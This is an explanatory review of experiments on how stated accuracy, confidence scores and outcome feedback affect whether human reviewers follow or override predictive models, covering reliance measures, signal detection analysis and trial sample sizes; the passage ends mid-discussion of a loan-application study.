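# How stated accuracy, confidence scores and outcome feedback change reliance on predictive models

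## The reviewer's task and what can be shown

A predictive model is a computer program that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something unknown about it, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether an X-ray shows a disease, or whether a person leaving prison will commit another crime. Organisations that use such models for decisions about people often have a human reviewer, who sees the model's prediction and then makes the final decision. Laws and policy recommendations on automated decisions treat the reviewer as a safeguard against erroneous or biased output, as Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) note in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*.

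The organisation also chooses what the reviewer sees next to the prediction. It can state how accurate the model is overall, show a score for how likely this prediction is to be correct, or report how earlier cases turned out. Researchers have varied all three in experiments, mostly with laypeople doing short online tasks, to learn how the information changes people's decisions and whether it helps them catch wrong predictions.

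One recurring task in this research is predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) uses profiles of defendants from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014. Each profile lists the defendant's gender, age, race, number of earlier adult offences, number of juvenile misdemeanours, number of juvenile felonies, current charge and the severity of that charge. A model trained on other defendants' profiles predicts whether the defendant will reoffend within two years. The reviewer sees the same eight facts and can follow the prediction or override it. In a live case, it may take the full two years to learn whether the prediction was correct.

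### Reliance, trust and calibration

Reliance refers to whether a reviewer follows or overrides a prediction, while trust refers to what the reviewer believes about the model or reports on a questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same distinction between attitude and observable behaviour and point out that the two can differ. A person may think highly of a system merely because its answers match their own, or may have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

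Researchers often use "trust" more loosely than this. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an opinion. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) use four measures of "trust", two based on what people reported and two on counts of what they did. To interpret a claim that a display raised trust, readers need to know which of these the experimenters measured.

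A reviewer over-relies on a model by following a wrong prediction and under-relies on it by overriding a correct one. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, used the older terms misuse and disuse for much the same failures. They also warned that treating reliance as on or off is a simplification, since it is often a matter of degree. This matters little for yes-or-no predictions. But when a model outputs a number, a reviewer can move their estimate part of the way towards it, so researchers need a different measure.

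Both terms grade a decision by how it turned out, which is a problem in tasks where chance strongly affects the outcome. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications with identical entries, for which a model makes the same prediction. One borrower defaults and the other repays. If reliance is graded by outcome, a reviewer who followed the model both times relied on it appropriately once and over-relied once, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the reviewer's strategy. They consider reliance appropriate if the reviewer follows the model where it is expected to do better than the reviewer, and not elsewhere.

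Calibrated reliance means following the model when it is more likely than the reviewer to be right, and not otherwise. A reviewer whose reliance is perfectly calibrated will still follow some wrong predictions, and probably quite a few when forecasting crime. Counting over-reliance by outcomes is still useful because an experimenter who knows the true answers can do it directly, whereas judging calibrated reliance requires estimating whether the model or the reviewer was more likely to be right in each kind of case.

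In this field, "calibration" can also describe the model alone. A model's confidence scores are well calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. Scores and reliance can each be well calibrated without the other. A reviewer may ignore well-calibrated scores, which leaves their reliance badly calibrated. If the scores are too high across the board, a reviewer who takes them at face value will follow the model in cases where their own judgement was more likely to be right.

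### Why telling cases apart matters

Reviewers who follow a model equally often can differ widely in accuracy, depending on which predictions they override. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a model that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds of cases. With 300 defendants, for example, the model is right about 200 and wrong about 100, and the reviewer follows 200 predictions and overrides 100. If the reviewer overrides exactly the 100 wrong predictions, all 300 final decisions are correct. If the reviewer overrides 100 correct predictions instead, only 100 final decisions are correct, an accuracy of 33%.

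Now take a reviewer who cannot tell wrong predictions from right ones, and whose 100 overrides therefore land at random. About 33 of them correct an error and about 67 spoil a correct prediction. The final decisions are right for roughly 167 defendants, or 56%, where the model with no reviewer at all would have managed 67%. In general, if a model is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases and the reviewer follows a share *r* of its predictions without regard to whether they are correct, the accuracy of the final decisions is

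*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*).

For any model that is right more than half the time, this accuracy is lower than *a* unless the reviewer follows every prediction, in which case it equals *a*. A reviewer of this kind therefore adds no check. At best, the organisation pays a salary to get the model's own accuracy, and wrongly believes that somebody is catching the errors.

As in the example, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways a reviewer can lose accuracy. The reviewer can follow the model too often or too seldom, or follow it in the wrong cases. The same separation underlies the distinction between average trust, which is one level of reliance applied to all predictions, and case-level trust, which is reliance that differs between the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Despite the word "trust", both terms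 describe behaviour. Information that changes only average trust reduces one type of error but increases the other. For example, people who follow the model more often in all cases override fewer correct predictions but also fewer wrong ones.

### What each kind of information can tell

Stated accuracy is the share of test cases that reviewers are told the model predicted correctly. Test cases are cases with known outcomes that the model's makers held back from training. Rechkemmer and Yin told participants that they had evaluated the model on a large data set and that its predictions were correct for a given percentage of the people in it. This figure describes all cases together, so a model that is right about 70% of defendants, as the models in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment were, has the same stated accuracy for a 50-year-old first offender as for a 19-year-old with a long juvenile record.

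The figure also depends on the test data. The same model can be more accurate on one set of people than on another, and the reviewer's cases may resemble neither.

Even a sensible reviewer can use stated accuracy only to decide whether to rely on a model in general, not to decide which of its predictions to override. Fok and Weld observe that someone who knows only how often the model has been right may well be wise to always defer to it, but that this policy cannot make the person and the model together more accurate than the better of the two alone.

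A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that a particular prediction is correct. In a yes-or-no task, it normally lies between 0.5 and 1 because the model predicts the answer with the higher estimated probability. Since the score is specific to each case, in principle it gives reviewers what they need to tell more reliable predictions from less reliable ones.

Suppose that the 70% model gives half its predictions a score of 0.85 and the other half 0.55, for an average of 0.70, and that the scores have good confidence calibration. A reviewer who is right 65% of the time in both groups, and who knows it, should follow the model in the first group and their own judgement in the second. The final decisions will then be right 75% of the time, more often than either the reviewer or the model alone. The gain depends on this calibration, and Rechkemmer and Yin note that a model's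 raw scores can be poorly calibrated. It also depends on the reviewer having a fair idea of their own accuracy.

Outcome feedback shows the reviewer what actually happened in a case after the decision. The reviewer has to work out what these past cases imply for the next one. Outcome feedback also provides an observed accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions in the cases the reviewer has worked on. The reviewer can build up this figure case by case or receive it as a summary. Rechkemmer and Yin gave participants a summary after 20 cases, with the model's share of correct predictions beside the participant's own.

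A summary of that kind is much like a stated accuracy from a very small test. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will, by chance, get 14 or fewer right in about one in five sets of 20 predictions.

Feedback on individual cases is more informative than a summary because it shows which predictions failed. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who know that automatic exposure usually works but can err on snowy landscapes, so they override it when they see snow. A reviewer of defendants could in principle learn, in a similar way, that the model tends to be wrong about a certain kind of person. But this requires enough errors to form a pattern and outcomes that arrive soon enough to be useful, and outcomes arrive slowly when the prediction covers two years.

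### The two-judgement experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design, the Judge-Advisor System, in which the participant is the judge and the model is the advisor. Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment is fairly typical. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. The events were real, so the experimenters knew every answer.

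Participants first read instructions that explained what a confidence score means and gave the model's stated accuracy. For each case, they read the profile and recorded their own yes or no. The screen then displayed the model's yes or no, its confidence score and a reminder of the stated accuracy. Next, participants recorded a final yes or no, which could differ from their first, and gave a numerical estimate of how likely the model's prediction was to be correct. They did 20 cases without learning any outcomes, received the summary of observed accuracy, and did 20 more.

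The experiment tests the effect of information by randomly assigning participants to see different versions of it. Some participants read that the model's accuracy was 60% and others that it was 90%, but both groups saw the same predictions and confidence scores. If the 90% group followed the model more often, the stated accuracy was the likely reason. Other experiments compare people who see a piece of information with people who do not.

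Some differences in procedure matter for interpreting the results. Rechkemmer and Yin paid participants $1.50, plus $1 if their final answer was correct in one case drawn at random from the 40. Tsuchiya and Baba paid a flat $5.50 for about 50 minutes' work, which gave participants less reason to weigh each prediction. They also required full marks on a short quiz about the procedure, then set three practice cases and revealed the correct answers, so participants received a little outcome feedback before the main experiment began. Guo and colleagues describe a variant in which people judge a whole batch of cases alone, then go through the same batch again with the model's predictions.

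Experimenters ask for a first judgement because a final answer that matches the model's may not have been influenced by the model. If the model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and the reviewer's final answer is yes, the reviewer may have changed their mind or may have thought so from the start. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance only for cases in which the person's own answer differs from the model's, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise holds that reliance cannot be inferred when the two agree at the outset. Recording a first answer lets the experimenter identify the disagreements and see who switched to the model's answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer.

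The question may alter the behaviour it is meant to measure. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, describes two ways this could happen. People who have already worked through the evidence can compare the prediction with their own judgment, and may notice more easily when it is wrong. They may also feel committed to the answer they wrote down, and refuse to change it when the prediction is right. Both effects would make people follow the model less, but the first would help them catch more of its errors, while the second would leave more of their own uncorrected.

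In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with a model's help. They add that revising a finished answer takes effort, because a person has to reconsider a question they had settled, and people tend to avoid that effort. A person who sees the model's answer first may instead use it as a starting point and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

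Many reviewers outside the laboratory work in that reverse order. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that assesses the risk that prison inmates in Catalonia will reoffend. The official sees the system's assessment first, then presses one button to confirm it or another to modify it. The official never records a judgement of their own, and the screen does not show how accurate the system is. Participants in two-judgement experiments therefore follow a different routine from these officials. An organisation that wanted to measure its own reviewers' reliance would have to add a first judgement, at least in a sample of cases, and allow for the chance that reviewers behave differently in that sample.

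## Measuring reliance and error detection

To test whether its reviewers' reliance is calibrated, an organisation needs past cases whose outcomes it knows but the reviewers do not. Reviewers judge each case before and after seeing the model's prediction in the planned display. An analyst takes the cases where the reviewer's first answer differed from the prediction and groups them by something the reviewer could see, such as the defendant's age or the confidence score. The analyst calculates how often the model was right in each group and how often reviewers switched to its answer. If reliance is calibrated, reviewers switch in the groups where the model is usually right and keep their own answers in the groups where it is usually wrong.

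Most experiments report simpler measures, and several of these cannot show whether reviewers followed the model in the right cases.

### Agreement and switching

The agreement fraction is the easiest to compute:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the model's ÷ all cases.

Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions in 100 cases and gets 80 right. A reviewer who follows the 80 correct predictions and overrides the other 20 makes 100 correct decisions. A reviewer who follows 80 predictions chosen at random and overrides the rest makes about 68 correct decisions (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Someone who always follows the model makes 80. The first two reviewers both have an agreement fraction of 80%, so this measure cannot show whether a reviewer trusts the model in the right cases.

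The agreement fraction also includes cases in which the reviewer would have given the model's answer anyway. The switch fraction leaves these out:

switch fraction = switches to the model's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the model's.

The table shows how this works for a reviewer whose first answers were right in 68 of the 100 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
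| First answer agreed with the model | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Disagreed, then switched to the model's answer | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Disagreed and kept own answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

This reviewer disagreed with the model 40 times and switched 20 times, a switch fraction of 50%. The final answers were correct in 76 cases (54 + 14 + 8). But with the same number of switches, the reviewer could have made anywhere from 60 to 88 correct decisions, depending on how many of the switches were to wrong predictions. The switch fraction therefore measures only average trust, although it does so better than agreement.

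The denominator can also differ between papers. Rechkemmer and Yin divide by the number of disagreements, as above, whereas Raees and Papangelis describe the measure as the percentage of decisions that people change. If that means all decisions, the same reviewer scores 20%.

An organisation that does not want to ask for first answers can estimate switching by comparing a group that judges cases alone with a group that sees the model's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) did this for several older experiments in *Beyond AI advice*. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with a prediction but only 30% of the advised group do, then about a quarter of the people who would have disagreed switched to the model's prediction. The estimate is noisy when few people judge each case. Berger and colleagues also counted any apparent movement away from the model as zero, which raises the average.

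### Weight of advice

When the model and the reviewer both give numbers, researchers usually measure how far the reviewer moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate).

If a reviewer first puts a defendant's risk at 40%, sees a prediction of 80% and settles on 50%, the reviewer has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the prediction, a weight of 0.25. A negative weight means the reviewer moved away from the prediction, and a weight above 1 means the reviewer moved past it.

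The measure becomes erratic when the two estimates start close together. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), participants used a slider that moved in steps of 5 percentage points. Someone who started 10 points from the model's estimate could move towards it only by half the gap or all of it. The researchers therefore excluded every case with a gap of less than 15 points, and found much the same results with cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 points.

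Ahn and colleagues chose this measure partly because it does not depend on whether the model was right, so it separates people's reliance on the model from the model's accuracy. It therefore cannot show whether people moved towards good predictions or bad ones. An average weight can also mislead, since 0.5 may mean that everybody moved halfway to the prediction or that half the people ignored the model and the rest copied it. An analyst can recover some of this information by plotting the full distribution of weights, and by averaging separately over predictions that were closer to the truth than the reviewer's first estimate and those that were further from it.

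### Detecting wrong predictions

The error detection rate is the most direct measure of the reviewer as a safeguard:

error detection rate = wrong predictions that the reviewer overrides ÷ all wrong predictions.

In the table, the reviewer overrode 8 of the 20 wrong predictions, a rate of 40%. This rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because somebody who overrides everything detects every error. It should be reported with the false override rate, the share of correct predictions that the reviewer overrides, which here is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The random reviewer from earlier overrides 20% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the correct ones. Experimenters often leave out one of the two measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance.

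Some researchers count only the wrong predictions with which the person initially disagreed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this, as do experiments that report "relative self-reliance", the share of such cases in which people kept their own correct answer. The reviewer in the table disagreed with 14 wrong predictions and kept the right answer in 8, or 57%. The figure falls to 40% when all 20 wrong predictions are counted, because that total includes 6 cases in which the reviewer and the model made the same mistake. The 40% figure is better suited to an organisation that wants to know how many errors get through, while the 57% figure is more useful for studying how people respond to a disagreement.

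Data from real experiments show why the rate at which people reject wrong predictions should be compared with the rate at which they reject correct ones, and why it matters which cases are counted. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to rearrest. When people had first disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the model was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right, so they mostly stuck to their first answer either way. In many other cases, people had made the same mistake as the model. With those cases included, the averages imply that people caught only about 45% of all wrong predictions.

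Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from background noise, combines the two rates into a measure of skill and a measure of readiness to act. If *D* is the error detection rate and *F* the false override rate, then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*D*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*D*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.15) is about −1.04. Sensitivity is zero for a reviewer who overrides wrong and correct predictions equally often. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person wants before overriding, and it is positive for those who override reluctantly. The reviewer in the table has a *d′* of 0.78 and a *c* of 0.64. For the pooled disagreements, *d′* comes to only about 0.43. (Berger and colleagues treat following the model, rather than overriding it, as the positive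 response. This leaves *d′* unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*.)

Information that raises only average trust should raise *c* and leave *d′* unchanged, while information that helps people tell cases apart should raise *d′*, so the pair is well suited to comparing displays. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for reporting sensitivity and criterion separately because accuracy and agreement do not reveal whether an interface has changed how much evidence people want before they decide. Single scores can also hide differences in behavior. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers add the two kinds of appropriate reliance together or take their ratio. If the score is the share of correct predictions followed plus the share of wrong predictions overridden, then always following, never following and choosing at random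 all score 100%.

Signal detection has weaknesses too. Its formulas assume that the evidence follows normal curves of equal spread for correct and wrong predictions, which small samples cannot confirm. They also fail when a reviewer catches all the errors or none, because *z* is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in measuring how well participants told AI teammates from human ones. With only four wrong predictions, a reviewer who catches all of them gets a corrected rate of 0.9, and one who catches none gets 0.1. These rates give finite values of *z*, but the correction largely determines them, so individual scores from so few errors deserve little weight.

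### Separating two sources of loss

Unlike these measures, Guo and colleagues' framework shows how many more decisions would have been correct with better reliance. It compares the reviewer with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the case, the reviewer's first answer and the model's prediction. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, but doesn't know the outcome, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff in each case. If every correct decision is worth the same, the total payoff is the number of correct decisions.

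The lower reference point, which Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline, is the score from always using the model or always using the reviewer's first answer, whichever is higher. In the table's example, the model gets 80 cases right and the reviewer's first answers get 68, so the baseline is 80.

Suppose the 40 disagreements are of two recognisable kinds. In 30 of them the defendant has a long adult record, and the model is right in 24. In the other 10 the record is mostly juvenile, and the model is right in only 2. The rational decision-maker follows the model in the 30 cases and the reviewer in the 10, and gets 24 + 8 = 32 right. Adding the 54 cases in which both were right gives a total of 86. This is the rational benchmark, 6 more correct decisions than the baseline.

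The real reviewer got 76 decisions right, 10 fewer than the benchmark of 86. To divide up this shortfall, Guo and colleagues calculate how many decisions the rational decision-maker would get right if forced to switch exactly as often as the reviewer did, here 20 times. It would make all 20 switches in cases where the defendant has a long adult record, and 16 of them would be right. The reviewer's own answer is right in 2 of the 10 remaining cases of that kind and in 8 of the juvenile-record cases. With the 54 correct decisions from the other cases, the total is 80. The reviewer therefore lost 6 decisions (86 − 80) by switching too seldom and 4 (80 − 76) by switching in the wrong cases.

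In symbols, if *R* is the benchmark, *R*₀ the baseline, *R*ₘ the benchmark at the reviewer's own switch fraction and *B* the reviewer's result,

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀).

For this reviewer, the losses are 1.0 and 0.67. Dividing by *R* − *R*₀ expresses them relative to the largest possible gain from combining the two judgements.

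Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment that Gagan Bansal and colleagues had published in 2021. Online participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was about as accurate as they were. Only some participants saw explanations of the model's answers. People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but the explanations did not measurably improve their results further. The explanations seemed to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance.

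The reanalysis supports this only in part. Participants did follow the model more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little, so persuading them to trust it less overall would have gained almost nothing. Nearly all of their shortfall was discrimination loss, meaning that they followed the model on the wrong questions.

The benchmark is harder to estimate than the example suggests. If every case is a different text, the analyst has no repeated cases from which to learn how often the model is right. The analyst can treat each case's known outcome as its probability, but this assumes a rational decision-maker who knows almost every answer in advance, which inflates the benchmark and probably the discrimination loss too. Grouping similar cases avoids this but discards information and sets the benchmark too low. Guo and colleagues tried both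 methods and reached the same conclusion about the LSAT experiment.

Estimating *R* − *R*₀ before running a trial is also worthwhile. In another reanalysed experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the model was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. The benchmark *R* was barely above the baseline *R*₀, so even perfect reliance could have improved only slightly on the model alone.

### How many wrong predictions a trial needs

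Error detection depends only on the wrong predictions, which are usually a minority. Suppose that an organisation wants to know whether a new display raises the error detection rate from 40% to 50%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of judgements of wrong predictions per group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its "power") of finding the difference if it exists. With rates of 40% and 50%, *n* is about 385. If each reviewer sees 20 cases from a model that is right 80% of the time, each sees four wrong predictions, so the trial needs about 97 reviewers per group. It would need about four times as many reviewers to distinguish 40% from 45%.

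These numbers are too low because they were calculated as if four judgements by one person came from four people. Some reviewers override readily and others hardly ever, so each further judgement by the same person adds less information. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wrong predictions each reviewer sees and *ρ* is the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer. If *ρ* is 0.2, a value chosen here for illustration, 385 judgements become 616, which takes 154 reviewers per group. Adding reviewers generally helps more than lengthening sessions. Even if each reviewer saw 100 cases instead of 20, the study would still need 93 reviewers per group.

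The analysis also has to account for repeated judgements by the same participant. Ahn and colleagues used mixed models, a form of regression that allows for each participant's own tendencies. Reviewers should see different wrong predictions, because a result based on the same four cases may not carry over to others. An analysis limited to first disagreements needs still more data. At the rate in the table, 14 of every 20 wrong predictions are usable, so it takes 550 to get 385 usable ones, even before the correction for repeated judgements.

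By this standard, Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment was reasonably large. Each of its eight groups had between 138 and 163 participants, and each participant saw four wrong predictions in the second half. Many organisations have far fewer reviewers. An organisation with 15 could detect only a very large change, and would do better to use its results to check for gross failures, such as reviewers who override almost nothing.

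### Planting known errors

The more accurate the model, the more judgements a study needs to collect its errors. At 95% accuracy, collecting 385 wrong predictions takes 7,700 judgements. Experimenters therefore often raise the error rate. They can select more of the past cases that the model got wrong, or reverse correct predictions.

Using a model's real errors is a more reliable way to test error detection than reversing its correct predictions. Models tend to fail on hard or misleading cases, which people often find hard too. A reversed prediction may fall on an obvious case, such as a 60-year-old first offender labelled high risk. Reviewers will catch many of these and still miss the model's real errors. A reversed prediction also needs a made-up confidence score, which can affect whether reviewers notice the error. Planting either kind of error in live work puts people at risk unless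 someone intercepts the decision before it takes effect, which is a good reason to use closed cases.

Even real errors distort the result if there are too many of them, because the best criterion depends on how common errors are. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the theory for warning systems. The best criterion follows from the frequency of the signal, the observer's sensitivity, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. For a reviewer, the rule is to override only if the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to arise from a wrong prediction as from a correct one, where

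*β* = (share of correct predictions ÷ share of wrong predictions) × (cost of a needless override ÷ cost of a missed error).

The reviewer in the table has a *d′* of 0.78. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious and 20% of predictions are wrong, *β* is 4. To get the most decisions right, this reviewer should override only about 3 predictions in 100, and would detect about 8% of the errors. If the experimenter makes half the predictions wrong, *β* falls to 1. The same reviewer, with the same ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, should now detect about 65% of the errors and override about 35% of the correct predictions. An organisation that used the 65% as a forecast for everyday work would greatly overestimate how many errors the reviewer would detect.

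Real reviewers will not adjust this precisely, and they cannot adjust at all unless they notice the error rate. Rechkemmer and Yin picked cases so that the model was right in either 11 or 19 of the first 20, told participants the result, and found that it affected how often they followed later predictions. A trial with many planted errors should therefore withhold outcomes until the end, unless it is testing outcome feedback. Even without seeing outcomes, reviewers may become suspicious after a run of strange predictions.

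The distortion is smaller when a trial compares two displays and both groups see the same cases. An analyst can also recompute the final accuracy for the real error rate. If a model is right in a share *a* of everyday cases, the accuracy of the final decisions is *a*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*)*D*. This corrects for the mix of cases but not for a shift in the criterion. With the rates from the trial in which the model was wrong half the time, the formula gives 65% for a model that is right 80% of the time, but the same reviewer would get just over 80% after adjusting to the real error rate. To measure how reviewers behave in everyday work, at least part of the trial has to run at the everyday error rate, with enough reviewers to make up for the scarcity of errors.

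The rule for *β* also affects what counts as a good detection rate. If releasing a dangerous person is four times as bad as needlessly overriding a correct prediction, a reviewer should override as readily when 20% of predictions are wrong as when 50% are wrong and the two mistakes are equally bad. An organisation has to decide how bad each mistake is before it can judge whether catching 8% of the errors is sensible restraint or a failure of oversight.

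## Stating the model's accuracy and correcting it in use

A model's stated accuracy is the same for every case, so it can change how often reviewers follow the model but cannot help them decide which predictions to override. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model, and has no other way to tell when it is wrong, gets the most decisions right by following every prediction. Stating a high accuracy can therefore increase the number of correct decisions while removing the check that the reviewer was supposed to provide.

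### Stated accuracy and a summary of results

The most detailed evidence on how people respond to stated accuracy comes from *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), which reports three experiments with 3,793 Mechanical Turk workers. The experiments used the speed-dating task and two-judgement procedure that Rechkemmer and Yin later adopted, but without confidence scores. After 20 of the 40 cases, a single screen showed participants the share that they and the model had each got right.

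In the first experiment, all 1,994 participants saw the same 40 cases and the same predictions. One group read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that its predictions were correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that achieved these accuracies on 500 test cases but made identical predictions for the 40 cases. Halfway through, everyone saw a screen reporting an accuracy of 80%.

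Before that screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure at all. The three lower groups hardly differed from one another. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switch fraction between participants (eta squared 0.061) before the screen, but only 1.4% after it. Its share also fell for the agreement fraction, from 3.6% to 0.7%, and for participants' ratings of their own trust, from 4.9% to 0.8%. Half the participants could earn 10 cents for each correct final answer, up to $4 on top of a flat $1.50, but the bonus made no detectable difference.

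Even people who read the highest accuracy figures followed the model less than those figures justified. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) report that the agreement fraction in this experiment was about 75% for people who read no figure and only 80% for those who read 90% or 95%. Only 3.4% of participants did as well as the model on the first 20 cases, so nearly everyone would have done better by accepting every prediction than by keeping their own first answers.

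Yin and colleagues did not report whether the extra switching was to correct or wrong predictions, but the accuracy statement did not help people tell them apart. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and people are equally likely to follow its correct and wrong predictions. If their agreement fraction rises from 75% to 80%, the accuracy of their final decisions rises from 65% to 68%, but their error detection rate falls from 25% to 20%.

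The second experiment tested summaries far above and below 80%. Its 757 participants read that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%, and the researchers picked cases so that the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 right. The stated figure affected switching in both versions before the summary, and it still did after a summary of 100%. After a summary of 55%, Yin and colleagues found no significant difference in switching between people who had read 60% and people who had read 90%.

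The stated figure may still have mattered, however. In the third experiment, 1,042 people read a stated accuracy of 50% or 90% and then saw a summary showing 55%, 80% or 100%. Everyone then received the same 20 predictions, 80% of them correct. People who had seen a better summary switched more often, whichever stated accuracy they had read. But the stated accuracy also made a difference after every summary, including the one showing 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that they could detect this effect because the stated figures were further apart than the 60% and 90% used before. Together, the experiments suggest that a poor summary weakens the influence of stated accuracy but may not remove it.

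In all three experiments, people saw the model's observed accuracy only as a percentage on one screen and never learned which predictions had been wrong.

### How people compare the model with themselves

In the first experiment, people followed the model more after the summary whatever accuracy they had read, even if they had read 90% or 95% and then learned that the model was right only 80% of the time. If those people had been comparing the summary with the stated accuracy, they should have followed the model less. Yin and colleagues considered whether people instead compared their own score with the model's stated accuracy or with its observed accuracy.

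To find out which, they looked at participants whose own score lay between the model's stated and observed accuracy. For example, a participant might read that the model's accuracy is 60%, get 70% of cases right themselves, and then see that the model got 80% right. If they compare their own score with the stated figure, they should rely on the model less, but if they compare it with the observed figure, they should rely on it more. Participants in this position relied on it more. Among those who had read 60%, the switch fraction rose by 15 percentage points for the 75 people without a bonus and by 11 points for the 71 people with one. The rises were larger among those who had read 70%, but these groups had only 14 and 16 people and the results were not statistically significant.

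This explanation did not fit people who had read that the model was 90% accurate, then saw that it had scored 55%, and had themselves scored below 55%. The model had still beaten them, so by this explanation they should have relied on it more, but they did not. Yin and colleagues suggest that the large gap between the model's stated and observed accuracy offset the effect of comparing its score with their own.

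The analysis was exploratory, and every participant saw a summary, so the researchers could not measure how much the switch fraction would have risen through practice or fatigue alone. The third experiment provides better evidence that observed accuracy matters, since the researchers randomly assigned people to different levels of it. But those groups had also seen different predictions in the first half, so the summary screen may not account for the whole difference.

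Yin and colleagues recommend that people make some predictions themselves before they use a model, to find out how good they are at the task. This works only if somebody tells them their score. Where outcomes take years to arrive, the organisation would have to test people on closed cases.

### Why the experiments disagree

Lai and Tan (2019) found in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* that even a very low stated accuracy made people follow a model more, which seems to contradict the speed-dating results. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. People working alone were right 51% of the time, no better than chance, while the model was right 87% of the time. The researchers tested each version of the display on 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each and did not record a first answer. People who saw only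 the model's prediction were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those who were also told that the model's accuracy was about 87%.

Other groups saw the same predictions with false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% or 50%. Even people told that the model was 50% accurate, the same as a coin toss, followed it more than people given no figure. But in the speed-dating experiment, stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had made almost no difference.

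The wording may explain this. Lai and Tan told some participants that the accuracy was 50% and that this meant the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times". These participants followed the model about 10% less than those who saw the bare percentage, and not significantly more than those who saw no figure. Yin and colleagues' instructions had already explained that the predictions were correct for the stated percentage of people. People who were unsure of their own answers may have taken a bare percentage beside the prediction as a sign that the model was good. This is a guess, since the two experiments differed in many other ways.

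Lai and Tan's data also suggest that people can become much more accurate while still missing most of a model's errors. One group saw the model's predictions, with the words that most influenced them highlighted, but no accuracy figure. They followed 78.7% of predictions, about as many as the group told that the model was 87% accurate, and got 72.5% of the reviews right. These numbers imply that they overrode about 26% of the wrong predictions and 21% of the correct ones. They did better than unaided people mostly because they usually followed a good model, and only slightly because they noticed its errors.

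People who were told the model was 87% accurate followed its correct predictions significantly more often than its wrong ones, but this is weak evidence that the figure helped them spot errors. The only other group with a significant difference had seen words highlighted at random, and those highlights could not have indicated which predictions were wrong.

In a study by He and colleagues, stated accuracy had no effect. The researchers asked 281 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to decide ten loan applications, first alone and then with a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. A second group also read that the model's accuracy was 75%, and a third read the same figure with an analogy to the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast, the protection the AstraZeneca vaccine gave against covid, or the punctuality of French trains. The model got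 seven of the ten cases right.

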